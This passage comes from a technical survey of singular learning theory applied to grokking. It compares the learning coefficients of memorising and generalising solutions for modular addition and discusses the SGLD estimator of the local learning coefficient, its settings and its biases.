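| k | Crossing if λ_mem ≈ n | Share of the table | Crossing if each example adds log p | Share of the table |
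|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 4% | 130 | 5% |
| 4 | 212 | 8% | 306 | 11% |
| 10 | 530 | 19% | 909 | 32% |
| 20 | 1,060 | 38% | 2,034 | 72% |

The crossings come later in the second version because log p is smaller than log n once n exceeds p. The gap between the two columns is a fair measure of how much the growing "constant" matters.

The new equation has the same form as the one for the pentagon and the hexagon, with log p as the difference in loss and kp as the difference in λ. The memorising region as a whole acts like a solution with a high loss and a negligible λ, even though each set of memorising weights fits the training data and may have a high λ when measured on the training loss. On this reading, the posterior's move to the generalising solution is an ordinary trade of more complexity for less loss, which fits Chen and colleagues' expectation that λ increases in a Bayesian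 transition. The λ that falls during grokking would be a different quantity, measured for one particular network on its training loss.

The prediction for label noise also changes once memorisation adds to the free energy for every example stored. With 1% wrong labels, storing the whole training set lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats per example compared with following the rule. But it adds log p per example to the free energy, or 4.7 nats at p = 113, so the late return to memorisation disappears. That return depended on the memorising solution's λ staying fixed while the number of stored labels grew.

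The predicted switch is sharp. At p = 53 and k = 4, each additional example near the crossing multiplies the odds in favour of the generalising solution by about 26. One or two examples are therefore enough to move the odds from 10 to 1 against it to 10 to 1 in its favour, whereas the same change took about 260 examples for the pentagon and the hexagon.

### Critical dataset sizes in trained networks

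Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a threshold with the same structure in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call an internal mechanism that produces the network's answers a circuit, and a circuit is efficient if it can produce answers of a given confidence with a small weight norm. Weight decay strengthens efficient circuits and weakens inefficient ones. A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already handles the new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues call the training set size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

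They tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorisation. To isolate generalisation, they trained others on large parts of the table and kept those in which the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the output. At a fixed level of output, the norm rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones, although the generalising networks' norms varied a good deal between random seeds.

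They also used the theory to predict a new effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on the whole table until it generalised, then continued training on a small subset of it. If the subset was small enough, the network went back to memorising, and accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this because weight decay acts on both circuits alike. A penalty that consisted only of λ wouldn't depend on weight decay either, so this result is consistent with both penalties.

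Near the threshold, they also found networks that only partly generalised. Of 200 runs from random starting weights, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy long after fitting the training set. One run with 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for 10 million more before rising to 100%.

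The threshold depended on where training started. Networks that had already generalised fell to an accuracy of about 70% when Varma and colleagues cut the training set to 800–1,000 examples. A network that started from random weights ended at a similar accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because initialisation and training dynamics affect which circuits the network learns. Such a gap is also common near first-order transitions, where a system can remain in its old state after another has become more favourable, as water can stay liquid below 0 °C. The posterior does not depend on where training started, so at most one of the two numbers could be its critical sample size.

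These numbers allow a crude check of the λ calculation. With n = kp, a threshold of 800–1,000 examples implies a k of 7 to 9, and 2,000 examples implies 18. With a penalty of log p per example, k is 5 to 6 and 11 respectively. The rough count for five frequencies gave 10, so the orders of magnitude agree. The support is weak because the calculation leaves out constants and k comes from counting parameters. Varma and colleagues point out that some memorising networks give a + b and b + a the same answer. Such a network has about 15% fewer separate facts to store when it trains on 30% of the table, which would move the crossing to a larger n.

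Other training runs are weaker evidence about the threshold. Nanda and colleagues used 3,830 examples, well above all of these estimates, so the generalising solution should have more mass there, as their result suggests. A successful run gives only an upper limit on the critical size, and a failed run on a smaller set does not establish a lower one, because the network may simply need more time. Varma and colleagues note that the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and that their critical size is well below the smallest set on which anyone had shown grokking.

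Varying p would be a better test. If λ_gen is proportional to p, the threshold is roughly proportional to p too, so its share of the table falls as p grows. With k = 10 and a penalty of log p per example, the threshold is 32% of the table for p = 53 and 14% for p = 113. A threshold at a fixed share of the table would be evidence against the calculation. Varma and colleagues used p = 113 in all their modular arithmetic experiments, so their results don't show how the threshold changes with p.

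Their experiments raise two difficulties for the λ account. The first is that, above the critical size, the generalising circuit needs less weight norm than the memorising one, which lowers c_gen relative to c_mem. With equal training losses and fixed λs, the free energies can cross only if c_gen is higher than c_mem.

The other difficulty is that some networks generalise only partly. In Varma and colleagues' networks, accuracy after ungrokking changed smoothly with the size of the training set. If the posterior had only two regions, and the odds between them changed by a factor of 26 with each example, hardly any training set would be close enough to the crossover to produce a mixture. But a single network can contain both circuits and add their outputs, so intermediate solutions exist, and a realistic free energy calculation would have to include them.

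### The posterior for modular addition

The direct test would be to sample the posterior of a modular addition network at a series of training set sizes, as Chen and colleagues did for the autoencoder, and see whether the posterior moves from memorising to generalising weights. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest work is *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023). They calculated the posterior for a wide two-layer network that squares its inputs, as Cullen and colleagues' network does. The calculation uses a Gaussian prior with an added weight penalty, which they chose to keep the mathematics tractable. It becomes exact in a limit where the width and p both go to infinity.

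Because addition modulo a prime p is highly symmetric, the posterior for a neuron's weights splits into separate parts, one for each frequency. When the assumed noise in the labels is high, these weights fluctuate around zero. Rubin and colleagues lowered the noise for a network with p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, and at a variance of about 0.227 a second group of likely weights appeared, with a definite non-zero amplitude at one frequency. Both groups coexisted until the variance reached about 0.175, where the second became dominant. Over this range, the error of the averaged prediction fell by 30%. This is a first-order transition in the posterior, and it leads to the same kind of periodic weights that trained networks have.

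It isn't a transition from memorising to generalising, however. Rubin and colleagues trained on all p² sums and varied the noise instead of the number of examples. They describe lowering the noise as similar to adding data, but the training set already contains the whole table, so there are no unseen sums. They also say that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. Before the transition, their network has learned very little of the table, so it hasn't memorised it. The calculation also doesn't involve λ.

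Sampling at different values of n would also be hard in practice. Chen and colleagues' chains already got stuck in a network with 18 weights, and Cullen and colleagues' network has 159 weights per hidden neuron at p = 53. Close to a sharp first-order switch, a sampler would have to cross between two distant regions many times to measure how much mass each one has.

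## Estimating the learning coefficient at a checkpoint

To estimate λ at one solution, a sampler only has to explore the nearby weights, not cross between regions. Lau and colleagues used this to build a method that works on any checkpoint, a saved copy w* of the network's weights. The method moves the weights randomly near w* and measures the average rise in training loss.

It draws weights w from a density proportional to

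exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

The first term favours weights with a low training loss, and the number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly. The second term acts like a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*, and γ is its stiffness. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

### Why the estimate approaches λ

We ignore the spring for now and write K for the excess loss over w*. The volume formula with m = 1 gives a volume of c·K^λ for the weights with excess loss below K, so the volume per unit of K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampler multiplies this by exp(−nβK), so K has a density proportional to K^(λ−1)·exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

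The same distribution gives the sampling noise. A single draw of nβK has a standard deviation of √λ, which is 20 when λ = 400. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces that to 2. In practice, most of the error comes from bias.

The estimator is easy to check on a quadratic loss in d dimensions, where the excess loss is ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d·w_d²) and h_i is the curvature in direction i. Each w_i then has a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh_i) and adds 1/(2nβ) to the mean excess loss. Summing over the d directions and multiplying by nβ gives λ̂ = d/2, whatever the curvatures are. For the loss w⁴, the estimator also gives the exact value, 1/4.

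When m is above 1, λ̂ converges slowly to λ. Cullen and colleagues differentiate the logarithm of the sampler's normalising constant with respect to β and find that λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the crossing lines of w₁²w₂², the area formula given earlier gives the more exact value ½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96). With nβ = 464, this is 0.38 instead of 0.5, and reaching 0.45 would take an nβ of nearly 70 million. Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating λ̂ at several temperatures and extrapolating to remove this error.

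The temperature is usually set to β = 1/log n, for which Watanabe proved that the estimate is asymptotically unbiased. The training loss near w* differs randomly from the population loss, and at β = 1 this noise shifts the estimate by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. With a smaller β, the sampler reaches weights with higher excess loss, where the noise matters less. Lau and colleagues give an expansion in which the remaining random error is of order √(λ/(2·log n)), or about 2.5 for λ = 100 and n = 3,830.

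Watanabe's proof covers a bounded region around w*. Lau and colleagues replaced the boundary with a quadratic penalty on distance from w*, with strength γ. They conjecture that the method still estimates λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it. They also use the same training data to find w* and to estimate λ there, and saw no harm from this in their tests.

### The algorithm

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. It takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step, so each takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step.

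1. Set β = 1/log n, choose γ and a step size ε, and compute L_n(w*) on the whole training set.
2. Start at w = w*.
3. Pick a random batch of training examples and record their average loss at w.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss, and change w by −(ε/2)·[nβ·gradient + γ·(w − w*)] plus normal noise of variance ε in every coordinate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Discard the losses from the early steps (the burn-in) and average the rest.
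7. Subtract L_n(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.
8. Run several such chains and average their results.

### What each setting does

**Inverse temperature.** The sampled weights have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so β controls how far above the minimum loss the samples are on average. For the usual 3,830 training sums, β = 1/log n gives nβ = 464. The average excess loss would then be 0.22 nats per example for a solution with λ = 100, and 2.2 nats for one with λ = 1,000, which is almost half the loss of a network that guesses at random. A higher nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum, but the sampler explores less. If nβ is too low, the sampler may leave the region around the checkpoint.

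Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30, whereas the rule would give about 160 for their p = 53 training set. Their formulas give a range of values for memorising solutions, the lowest of which is 2,800. For the estimate to reach 2,800 at nβ = 30, the sampled weights would need an average excess loss of 93. If the loss is averaged over examples, as in the definition of λ̂, a network that always outputs the mean label has a loss of only about 0.5, so the estimate could match the formula only if the sampler reached weights that perform far worse than that network.

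**Localisation.** *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers (2025)* describes the aim as a γ that lets the sampler cover the volume of the minimum without including its neighbours. The quadratic loss shows what happens when γ is too high. With the spring included, a direction of curvature h contributes

½·nβh/(nβh + γ)

to λ̂, instead of ½. Directions with h well below γ/(nβ) hardly count. The table works this out for a loss with four directions, whose true λ is 2, at nβ = 30.

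| Curvature h | γ = 0.5 | γ = 5 | γ = 50 | γ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Total λ̂ | 1.61 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

When γ is much larger than every nβh, λ̂ is close to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. The method then measures flatness in the ordinary sense, which λ was meant to improve on. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for difficult cases. Cullen and colleagues advise raising nβ before adding any spring, though their runs used γ = 5.

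**Step size.** Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting. For the quadratic loss, SGLD makes the variance in a direction with curvature h too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), where a = nβh + γ. The chain diverges once εa reaches 4, so the steepest direction limits the step size. But the variance takes about 3/(εa) steps to reach 95% of its final value, so with a small step size the flat directions need very long chains. A chain that stops too early underestimates λ because it hasn't had time to spread out along the flat directions.

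To choose a step size, Lau and colleagues calculate how often an exact version of the sampler would accept the proposed steps, and aim for 90–95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error and calls for a smaller step. (Their written instructions say to increase it, which must be a slip.)

The sampler starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so the early samples pull the average loss down. Lau and colleagues advise waiting until the recorded loss is completely flat before averaging, since even a slow rise can mean the estimate is far too low. In their tests on linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each chain as burn-in.

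Cullen and colleagues used three chains with ε = 10⁻⁴, 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each. If each draw is one step, the quadratic calculation implies that only directions with a curvature above about 10 had settled by the end of the burn-in. Running more chains reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias from directions that haven't settled, because all the chains start from the same point. Close agreement between short chains is therefore weak evidence that they have run long enough.

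### One network, many estimates

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly for a single trained network, changing only γ and the sampler's step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and the relationship between γ and λ̂ was log-linear at different step sizes.

They consider the pattern consistent with theory because the volume of weights the sampler can reach grows exponentially as the spring weakens. This explanation is doubtful, because λ is the exponent in the volume formula, not the volume itself. In the limit that Watanabe's theorem describes, a fixed γ shouldn't affect the estimate, so strong dependence on γ suggests that the sampler is far from that limit. The four-direction example shows one way such a pattern could arise. Its curvatures are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold increase in γ lowers λ̂ by 0.4 to 0.5.

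Cullen and colleagues conclude that estimated values are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical ones, and that two estimates are comparable only if they use the same sampler settings. If one paper reports a λ̂ of 500 and another reports 200, we therefore can't tell which network is simpler unless both papers used the same settings. Agreement with a formula to within a factor of two is also weak evidence when another reasonable choice of γ could have given a very different number. Cullen and colleagues keep the settings fixed and look at how λ̂ changes with p, with network width or during training.

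Fixed settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, however. In the column for γ = 5, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.43 and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.03, although each adds exactly ½ to the true λ. If the loss around a network became flatter during training with no change in λ, λ̂ would still fall. A ranking of two checkpoints by λ̂ would be more convincing if it stayed the same when the experimenter changed γ and the step size.

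Comparing networks of different sizes is harder still, because one step size may not suit them all. In their tests on linear networks, Lau and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest network to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. When they compared training methods on a single image network, they tuned the sampler only once for each set of experiments. They manually removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates.

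### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory requires w* to be a minimum of the loss, but a curve of λ̂ over training, such as those measured during grokking, also includes checkpoints where the loss is still falling. From such a point, the sampler can run downhill. Suppose that it settles around a nearby minimum w₀. The average sampled loss then reflects w₀, while the formula still subtracts the loss at w*, so

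λ̂(w*) ≈ λ(w₀) − nβ·(L_n(w*) − L_n(w₀)).

With nβ = 464, every 0.01 nats of difference between the two losses lowers λ̂ by 4.6. If λ(w₀) is 100, λ̂ becomes negative once the difference exceeds 0.22 nats.

The error should be largest early in training. Once a network has memorised its training set, its loss is close to zero, and a gap of 0.001 nats changes λ̂ by less than half a unit. Even then, the checkpoint may not be a minimum of the training loss. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the network settles where this pull balances the slope of the training loss, so the slope is not zero there. With a cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can usually reduce its loss further by scaling up its outputs, so there may be no minimum at any finite weights.

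Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward w* when estimates turn negative. Each change keeps the sampler closer to w* but also makes it more likely to miss the flat directions.

A more targeted remedy restricts the sampler to directions orthogonal to the gradient. The experimenter computes the gradient at w* once, then removes the component along it from every step, including the noise. The samples stay in a hyperplane through w* within which the loss has zero slope at w*, so the sampler has no immediate way downhill. The restriction removes only one direction out of thousands, which lowers the estimate by at most ½ in the quadratic case.

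However, a point with zero slope can still be a saddle, and the sampler can then escape along a direction in which the loss curves downwards. The excluded direction also stays fixed as the sampler moves, so the loss may slope within the slice further from w*. No theorem gives the value that this version should return at an unstable checkpoint. The result is a rough measure of the loss's local shape, and it depends even more on the settings than an estimate at a minimum does.

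### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of the sampler because mathematicians can calculate their λ exactly. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. It computes a linear function, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. The neuron abx, the earlier example of crossing lines, is the smallest case.

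Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps with γ = 1, and the estimates followed the known values closely across all network sizes. The results were similar when they first trained the networks with SGD. But they compared each estimate with the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on λ at the solution tested.

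Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by generating solutions whose own λ is known. They compared five samplers, using a single chain for each estimate. They tested networks with up to about 100 million weights at the most degenerate solutions, where λ is lowest. For more typical solutions, they stopped at about 10,000 weights because the exact calculation takes so much computation.

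They plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, against the step size. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from one network to another. They also ordered pairs of solutions correctly more often, which matters more than the absolute value when a researcher follows λ̂ through training.

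Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version of SGLD to plain SGLD because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp version returns estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2 or fails to return a number. Plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value without obvious warning. The authors found the same difference in stability when they estimated λ for parts of a small language model, where the true values are unknown.

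There is no general proof that this sampling should work. Earlier results show that the basic Langevin method, which uses full gradients, diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly in the weights. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient grows too fast whenever N is at least 2. Cullen and colleagues' network has the same problem because its squared-error loss has degree six. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling in such models as an open theoretical problem.

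They found that plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. This matters for grokking because Cullen and colleagues use SGLD, and in their account the generalising solution is more degenerate than the memorising one. If the same bias occurs in their network, it would exaggerate the drop in λ̂ from memorisation to generalisation. Tests on linear networks can't show whether it does, because those networks have only a limited kind of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of perfect solutions, whereas in other models it can be lower.

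## The learning coefficients of the two solutions on modular addition

No one has calculated λ exactly for a trained network that adds modulo p. Researchers have instead compared the two solutions by measuring how λ̂ grows with p and by deriving formulas for a simplified network. The measurements support the idea that memorising solutions have a higher λ than generalising ones. The formulas, taken at face value, imply the opposite unless most of the network's neurons are idle.

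### Estimates for networks that generalise

Two researchers made the first measurements at a hackathon on singular learning theory in Melbourne in October 2023. Their network turns each of the two input numbers into a vector, multiplies the two vectors by separate weight matrices and adds the results. It applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, to the sum and produces a score for each of the p possible answers. They trained networks for five primes from 23 to 53 and averaged λ̂ over five training and sampling runs for each prime. They kept to small primes because, for primes above 50, their short training runs ended with a higher loss, which made the estimates noisier.

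The averages were almost linear in p, with a slope of about 8. The theory they compared this with gives a minimum effective dimension of 4p, the same as the earlier count for one frequency of the Fourier algorithm. They suggested that the slope was twice as large because the sampler was exploring weights that use two frequencies instead of one.

Whether the estimates are twice the theoretical value depends on how the learning coefficient is defined. The hackathon team defined it as d in a volume formula of the form ε^(d/2), so an effective dimension of 4p means λ = 2p. The estimator of Lau and colleagues returns λ, not d. If the slope of 8 describes the estimator's direct output, the estimates are four times the theoretical value for one frequency. The linear relationship is more reliable, since a constant factor doesn't affect it.

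The number of frequencies a network learned had little effect on its estimated λ. At p = 53, runs learned between four and seven frequencies, but their estimates were all within about 10% of each other. If each frequency added 2p to λ, a network with seven would have a λ 75% higher than one with four.

The team's explanation extends the example of the crossing lines, w₁²w₂², which has the same λ as w² alone. Suppose a network has learned c frequencies and its loss stays at zero as long as any k of them work. For each frequency, the weights that implement it exactly form a surface, and the network's weights lie where all c surfaces cross. If k = 1, the loss near the crossing behaves like the product of the squared distances to the surfaces, and λ is 2p regardless of how many frequencies the network has learned.

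For other values of k, applying the volume formula to the team's idealised loss gives

λ = 2p·c/(c − k + 1).

With k = 2, this is about 2.7p for four frequencies and 2.3p for seven. The idealised loss can therefore explain why the number of frequencies hardly matters, but not why the slope would be double that of a single frequency. The team noted that real networks with several frequencies have a much lower loss than the idealisation implies, and they expected the independence to hold only for moderate regularisation.

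### Networks that can only memorise

To isolate memorisation, the team trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation. Each pair of numbers has a random answer, the same for (a, b) and (b, a), so there is no rule to find apart from that symmetry. They used tables whose size p was a multiple of 5, up to 40, and trained on 80% of the entries.

For p up to 25, λ̂ followed 0.8p² almost exactly, apart from a constant offset, so it rose by about one for each additional training example. Above 25 the quadratic fit got worse. The table grows with p² but the number of weights in the network grows only with p, so the larger tables were too big for the network to memorise with a loss near zero. The team trusted the results for p between 5 and 25 most, and thought that larger networks would extend the quadratic range.

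At p = 25, the two fits give learning coefficients of about 500 for the memorising solution, before the offset, and 200 for the generalising one. The memorising networks also had higher estimates in the larger tables, up to p = 40. This is the best direct evidence that the memorising solution has the higher learning coefficient, as the account of grokking requires, though both fits are reliable only for p from 23 to 25.

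The exact match with the number of training examples may be partly coincidence. Modular addition is commutative, so the 500 training examples at p = 25 contain only about 308 distinct facts on average. A network that stored each fact once would have less to memorise than the fit suggests, but it could also store (a, b) and (b, a) independently because the two inputs have separate weight matrices.

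The control also changes the task, from modular addition to random answers. A network trained to convergence on random answers has no general rule to learn, so it may differ from one that has briefly memorised part of an addition table and is about to generalise. The network about to generalise may already contain parts of the Fourier algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

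These fits also give k = 8 in the rough crossover at n = kp. Any doubling of the estimates would apply to both fits and leave k unchanged. For p = 53, the crossover comes at 424 examples, or 15% of the table.

### Counting directions in a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in a simpler network. Each of its K hidden neurons has one incoming weight for every possible value of the first number, a, and one for every possible value of the second, b. The neuron adds the weights for the given a and b and squares the sum. Each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of these K squares. The network is trained with squared error, with a target of 1 for the right answer's output and 0 for the others.

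A neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. As with a ReLU neuron, rescaling the two sets against each other changes nothing, so at most 3p − 1 of its 3p directions can affect the network's output. If these directions are independent across neurons, the loss rises quadratically in K(3p − 1) of them. As with the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of such directions:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

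The proof requires that every neuron be active, that the neurons' squared responses be linearly independent, and that small changes in different neurons not cancel each other. Cullen and colleagues call the last condition "generic but not automatic". It holds for almost all weights, and λ is lower where it fails. But training doesn't choose weights at random. The Fourier algorithm gives many neurons closely related weights, which makes such conditions more likely to fail.

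For memorisation, they use a description of early training by Tian, in which the outgoing weights fit the training data quickly while the incoming weights hardly move. With the incoming weights frozen at random values, each output is a linear function of K adjustable weights. Then λ is p/2 times the number of neurons whose responses across the table are linearly independent. For a width K well below p², Cullen and colleagues place this value in the range

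p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

The lower bound comes from the inputs, which contain only 2p − 1 independent directions, and the upper bound counts every neuron as independent.

### The numbers at p = 53

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the two formulas give a λ of 2,782.5 to 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a generic generalising solution. The network has 162,816 weights, and a regular model of that size would have a λ of 81,408, so the generalising solution is almost regular by this formula. Its λ is also about three times the highest value for memorising, whereas the free-energy explanation of grokking needs it to be lower. This comparison is simple arithmetic on the formulas, not a published result.

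Cullen and colleagues allow for a solution that uses fewer neurons by replacing K with the effective width, the number of neurons with non-zero outgoing weights. Each such neuron adds 79 to λ at p = 53. The generalising solution's λ is below the upper bound for the memorising solution if the effective width is at most 343, about a third of the network. To be below the lower bound, the effective width would have to be at most 35, which is too few neurons if, as they say, a network needs a width of roughly 2p − 1, or 105, to represent modular addition.

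The range for the memorising λ can be narrowed to its upper bound, 27,136. Let u be a neuron's incoming weight from a and v its weight from b. The difference (u + v)² − (u − v)² is 4uv, so choosing weights that are non-zero for only one a and one b isolates a single entry of the table. Combinations of squared responses can therefore produce any pattern on the table, which means that the responses of random neurons are almost surely linearly independent as long as there are no more than p² neurons. The relevant limit on the effective width is therefore 343.

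A larger problem with the effective-width formula is that it assumes unused neurons add nothing to λ. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero doesn't affect the output, but increasing any of those weights from zero generally does. If the neuron's response is independent of the others', it adds p/2 to λ, or 26.5 at p = 53. If its incoming weights are also zero, the rule for products of powers gives (2p − 1)/4, or 26.25.

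If each unused neuron contributes 26.5, the generalising λ is 27,136 plus 52.5 times the effective width, which exceeds the memorising value at any effective width. Unused neurons alone therefore can't make the generalising λ lower than the memorising one, which the account of grokking requires it to be. The neurons' responses would also have to overlap, so that changing the outgoing weights of one has the same effect as changing those of another.

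### Comparing the solutions in the same weight space

In the formula for the memorising solution, only the outgoing weights can vary, whereas in the formula for the generalising solution, all the weights can. Every weight varies in the full network's posterior and in the sampler that produces λ̂. Freezing two-thirds of the weights for the memorising solution lowers its λ for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

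Cullen and colleagues also give a formula for early training that includes all the weights. It uses a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights, which makes λ half the number of independent weight directions that change the output. If every weight changed the output independently, λ would be half the number of parameters, slightly above the generic value for the generalising solution. With this formula, the generic counts don't clearly separate the two solutions.

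The form of the inputs lowers both counts. Adding the same amount to all of a neuron's weights for the first number and subtracting it from all its weights for the second leaves the neuron's input unchanged for every pair, so a neuron has at most 3p − 2 useful directions instead of 3p − 1. For p = 53, the network has 53³ = 148,877 outputs over the full addition table, so at most that many independent directions can change them. Counting directions on the full table therefore can't give a λ above half that number, about 74,439, which is less than the 80,896 from the generic formula.

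The limit is much lower for the training loss, which the sampler uses. With 40% of the table, there are 1,123 training sums and 59,519 output numbers, so the limit is about 29,760. A generic network of width 1,024 has more than enough weights to reach this limit, whether it memorises or generalises, so any difference between the two solutions must come from the special structure of their weights.

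Freezing the incoming weights in both solutions gives a fairer comparison. Suppose each neuron in the generalising network responds to a single frequency, so that its incoming weights follow one cosine wave in a and another in b. Squaring the sum of these waves produces a constant and waves in 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b. Each of these four waves is a combination of a cosine and a sine, so the outputs of all neurons with the same frequency are combinations of at most nine independent patterns, one of which is the constant shared by every frequency. With all 26 frequencies at p = 53, there are at most 26 × 8 + 1 = 209 patterns, however many neurons the network has.

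| Weights that vary | Solution | λ for p = 53 and K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | Memorising, with random incoming weights | 27,136 |
| Outgoing only | Generalising, with one frequency per neuron | at most 5,539 |
| All | Generalising, generic formula | 80,896 |
| All | Highest possible direction count on the full table | 74,439 |

With the incoming weights frozen, the generalising solution's λ is about a fifth of the memorising solution's, as the account of grokking requires. It is lower because many neurons repeat the same few patterns. The calculation assumes that each neuron follows a single wave exactly. Trained neurons do so only approximately, and a small deviation is enough to make their responses independent in the limit that defines λ.

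It is not known which solution has the lower learning coefficient in the full weight space. The generic formula doesn't cover the idealised Fourier weights, since 1,024 single-frequency neurons can't all have independent responses. For these weights, half the number of first-order directions would give only a lower bound, because directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic also contribute. Comparing the two solutions would require calculating that contribution both for the Fourier weights and for a memorising solution with all its weights free to vary.

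### The disagreement about width

Both sets of experiments found that λ̂ rises linearly with p in networks that generalise, but their results differ on how λ̂ depends on network size. For a fixed p, Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grows in proportion to the width K, even though networks of every width generalise. In the hackathon experiments, λ̂ rose only slightly with network size, much more slowly than the number of weights. That comparison used a single run for each network, and the largest network was more than three times the size of the smallest.

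Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow network's solution plus redundant neurons, because its λ would then be the same. This doesn't follow if unused neurons also raise λ. At p = 53, adding unused neurons to a fixed solution would raise λ by 26.5 per neuron, compared with 79 if the network used them all. The measured slope could in principle distinguish the two cases, but the sampler's settings can change λ̂ by far more than a factor of three, so a linear increase in λ̂ with K is compatible with both.

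Linear growth in p at fixed width doesn't identify the solution either. The generic generalising formula is linear in both p and K, but so are pK/2, the value for memorising with frozen incoming weights, and 3pK, the total number of weights. The hackathon results are more informative here because the memorising networks showed quadratic instead of linear growth.

The choice of loss function may plausibly explain the disagreement about width. Cullen and colleagues' squared error penalises any change in any output, including changes that leave the right answer well ahead. The hackathon networks use a cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat once the network is confident. If the right answer has a probability of 0.999, the second derivative of the loss with respect to its score is about 0.001. Small disturbances from extra neurons then barely change the loss, and a sampler working at a finite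 scale would miss many of the directions those neurons add.

This could also explain why each memorised example added only about 1 to λ in the hackathon measurements. With squared error, each training example fixes p output numbers and can add up to p/2 to λ, or 26.5 at p = 53. Cross-entropy mainly requires the right answer to score higher than the others by a wide margin, which constrains the weights much less.

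The two groups also used different activation functions and training schedules. Weight decay may matter too, since it can push a wide network towards a solution with few active neurons or leave the computation spread across many. Runs that changed only the loss function, with the same widths and sampler settings, would test the explanation based on cross-entropy.

A simpler check on Cullen and colleagues' measurements is to see how λ̂ changes with network width. At p = 53, a network with about 380 neurons has as many useful directions as there are output numbers in the training set. Beyond that width, a count of useful directions for the training loss should level off. If λ̂ kept rising in proportion to K, it would be measuring something else, such as the total curvature of the loss.

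### A memorising network with a lower estimate

There is at least one report of the opposite order outside modular addition. In a footnote to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) describes fitting a sine wave with a wide ReLU network, which memorised, and a linear regression on sines and cosines, which generalised. The ReLU network had the lower λ̂. Lakkapragada attributes this to the network's many singularities but does not present the data.

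Some of the gap may come from the sampler. In another of Lakkapragada's experiments, estimates for polynomial regression were well below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and they fell further when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so the restriction can't make the model singular. A more likely cause is that high powers of small inputs are almost zero. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the average square of x¹⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so changing its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss the sampler uses.

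A wide ReLU network also has many nearly flat directions, so the same problem could make its λ̂ too low. A regression on sines and cosines has few such directions, because each of its terms varies by a similar amount. The bias would therefore push the estimates toward the order that Lakkapragada found.

Even if the true values have that order, the two models don't compete in the same posterior. Grokking involves two solutions within one network, and one can't infer the λ of a generalising solution inside the ReLU network from the λ of a separate linear model. The sine example, like Lau and colleagues' lookup table, still shows that one can't assume a memorising model has the higher λ. The order depends on how each model represents its solution, so researchers have to establish it separately for each architecture and task.

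## The measured course of the learning coefficient during grokking

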